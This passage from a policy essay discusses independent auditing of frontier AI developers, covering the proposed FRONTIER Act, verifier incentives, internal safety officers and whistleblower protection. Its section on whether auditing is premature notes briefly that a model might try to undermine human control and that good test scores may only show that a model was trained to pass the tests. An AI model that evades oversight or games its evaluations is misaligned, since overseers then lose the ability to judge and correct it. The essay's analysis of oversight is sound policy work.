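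Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, for instance after a major release. That would make it harder to keep clearing new models based on an old review.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei wants the law to require them, and Anthropic has already started working with some. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it needed new invitations from OpenAI to extend its visit from two days to six. An embedded evaluator would not need invitations to stay, and might hear about a shortened test while there was still time to object. However, evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions.

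Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that regulates American brokers. Elon Musk suggested that competitors test each other's models. A competitor would have good reason to look for faults, but also a reason to exaggerate them to delay a rival's launch.

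Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants companies to have a duty to fix the faults testers find, and a clear division of responsibility so that evaluations do not become "a checkbox exercise".

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed of the bills before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the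 full House by 17 September.

The heaviest duties would fall on developers that, over three years, have earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low in both its products and its internal use of models. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften them first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

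A company could release a model without waiting for the verifier. At a rate of one every three weeks, Anthropic would publish eight or nine new system cards between two of the verifier's regular reports. If the verifier concluded that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have to file an extra report within seven days, but the model might already be on sale.

The table compares the bill with three existing arrangements.

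| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who licenses or authorizes the reviewer | Who can stop the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary outside testing of AI | AI company | varies | nobody | AI company |
| FRONTIER Act | AI company | AI company | Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| Boeing's delegated staff | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | FAA | FAA |
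| SUBSAFE | Navy | Navy | Navy | Navy's safety group |

A licensed verifier would be more independent than the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA, because it would be a separate organization and could have several clients. But few AI companies are large enough to need a verifier, so it could still depend heavily on each client. A verifier with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

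### Verifiers that compete for clients

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think competition would keep verifiers honest. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that no developer would want a verifier that charged more or had a reputation for being slow or incompetent. It also expects the threat of losing a licence to deter shoddy work.

A thorough reviewer might become known as slow. If developers choose their verifiers and prefer fast ones, the market would bring schedule pressure into the outside review as well. The risk of losing a licence would have to outweigh this pressure, and Fathom, which supports the bill, stresses that the government could revoke the licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

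Careless work can go years without a visible failure, however. If a careless verifier reports twice a year on a single company, and one in 20 of its reports is followed by a visible failure, it has a 60% chance of a clean record after five years. The Commerce Department would have to inspect the verifiers' work directly, without waiting for accidents.

The bill gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to make the recommended fix. This might also tempt verifiers to list every conceivable problem, like the consultants who padded safety cases in Haddon-Cave's account.

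Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to audit the auditors. They also want urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Companies could, for example, pay a fee to the government, which would assign the auditor. Drug companies already help fund the FDA through fees, but Congress attached the review deadlines to those fees. An AI agency funded this way would need protection against having similar deadlines attached to its fees.

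### Who would have to prove danger

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

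An aircraft maker must show that its design meets the rules before the FAA will certify it, but under this bill an AI company could go ahead unless the government showed that its model was about to cause a catastrophe. Limiting an emergency power is reasonable, because a government could abuse it to punish a company. But the evidence from a rushed test is often too weak to prove a model either safe or dangerous, and in that case the model would stay in use.

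Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal use that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". This is a lower threshold, because a risk can be unacceptable without being imminent. Lifland expects constant disputes over such judgements but supports the power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes a separate House bill from July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the government has also used existing powers, delaying Claude Fable with export controls.

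The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further and that following the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits.

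### Authority inside the company

Visiting auditors cannot attend every meeting where someone might cut a test short. After the Columbia shuttle accident, investigators recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. An AI company could similarly appoint a safety officer who has no launch targets, reports to the board and must sign off before any release or wide internal use. The chief executive might be allowed to overrule the officer, but only in writing and after telling the board. At Anthropic, the chief executive is one of the two people who decide which safeguards a model needs.

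The officer's power would depend partly on who sets their budget and who can dismiss them. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and said little. The FRONTIER Act would have auditors examine whether the senior staff responsible for a company's safety framework have real power. An auditor could start by asking how often those staff had refused to approve something and what happened after each refusal.

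A second change would be to require a written answer to every serious objection before release. When Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers, they conceded in their fax to NASA that colder, harder O-rings would take longer to seat, but asserted that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. Requiring evidence for each answer as well might have shown how weak that claim was. Written answers can still be wrong, and people in a hurry can resort to boilerplate. Boeing's engineers got answers to some of their questions about MCAS, and those answers did not prevent the crashes. The objector should therefore be able to appeal to the safety officer if an answer is unsatisfactory.

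People also need to be able to object without losing their jobs. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. Three former members of OpenAI's safety staff say the company dismissed them because they put safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three say they fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

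The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, report a serious safety incident to the government in confidence. The summary from Trahan's office does not mention any protection against dismissal for people who report. A confidential report also might not stop a release scheduled for the next morning, so employees would still need someone inside the company who could stop it.

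Companies could make all of these changes without waiting for Congress, and the changes would add far less delay than a 60-day wait. But companies could also abandon them just as easily. NASA weakened its own safety organization in the 1990s, when budgets were tight and the shuttle kept returning safely.

### Is it too early to audit?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks much of the discussion about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and good test scores may only show that training taught the model to pass the tests.

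Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence first. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could help set the standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication isn't enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many important details secret. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave some things out. They disagree mainly about how much evidence companies can safely publish and which task should come first.

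Cotra's criticism applies strongly to the FRONTIER Act, under which verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree on this, and a hurried one could defend almost any answer. Some of Lifland's colleagues favour capping the computing power companies use for AI research, which would avoid the problem because an inspector could measure computing power without deciding whether a model is safe.

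While the science matures, auditors can check simpler facts that bear directly on schedule pressure. They can establish how many days testers had with the final model, whether the company changed a threshold after seeing the results, who objected, and what the executives had read before they signed. Such an audit could miss a dangerous model that had passed through an orderly process, but it would reveal a rushed review.

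### Small companies and foreign rivals

Mandatory review could protect the largest companies from competition, because they can best afford lawyers and auditors. Recent state laws exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. OpenAI and Anthropic support mandatory review, which may add to the suspicion that it favors large companies.

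This objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act's verification rules, since no startup has $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. The bill may even be too lenient on small companies, because officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model could then escape the main check. A waiting period might be harder on a startup with one product and little cash, unless the rule covered only models that advanced the frontier.

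Delays could also help foreign competitors. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He believes the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and wants to preserve that lead with export controls on advanced technology. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

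These positions conflict less over a two-month safety review than over a general slowdown. Still, Gould and Bostock's estimate suggests that a 60-day wait could use up about four months of the lead if China did not slow down too. A legally required wait would be easier on American companies than a voluntary one. Amodei writes that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited alone would risk falling behind. A law would make its domestic competitors wait too.
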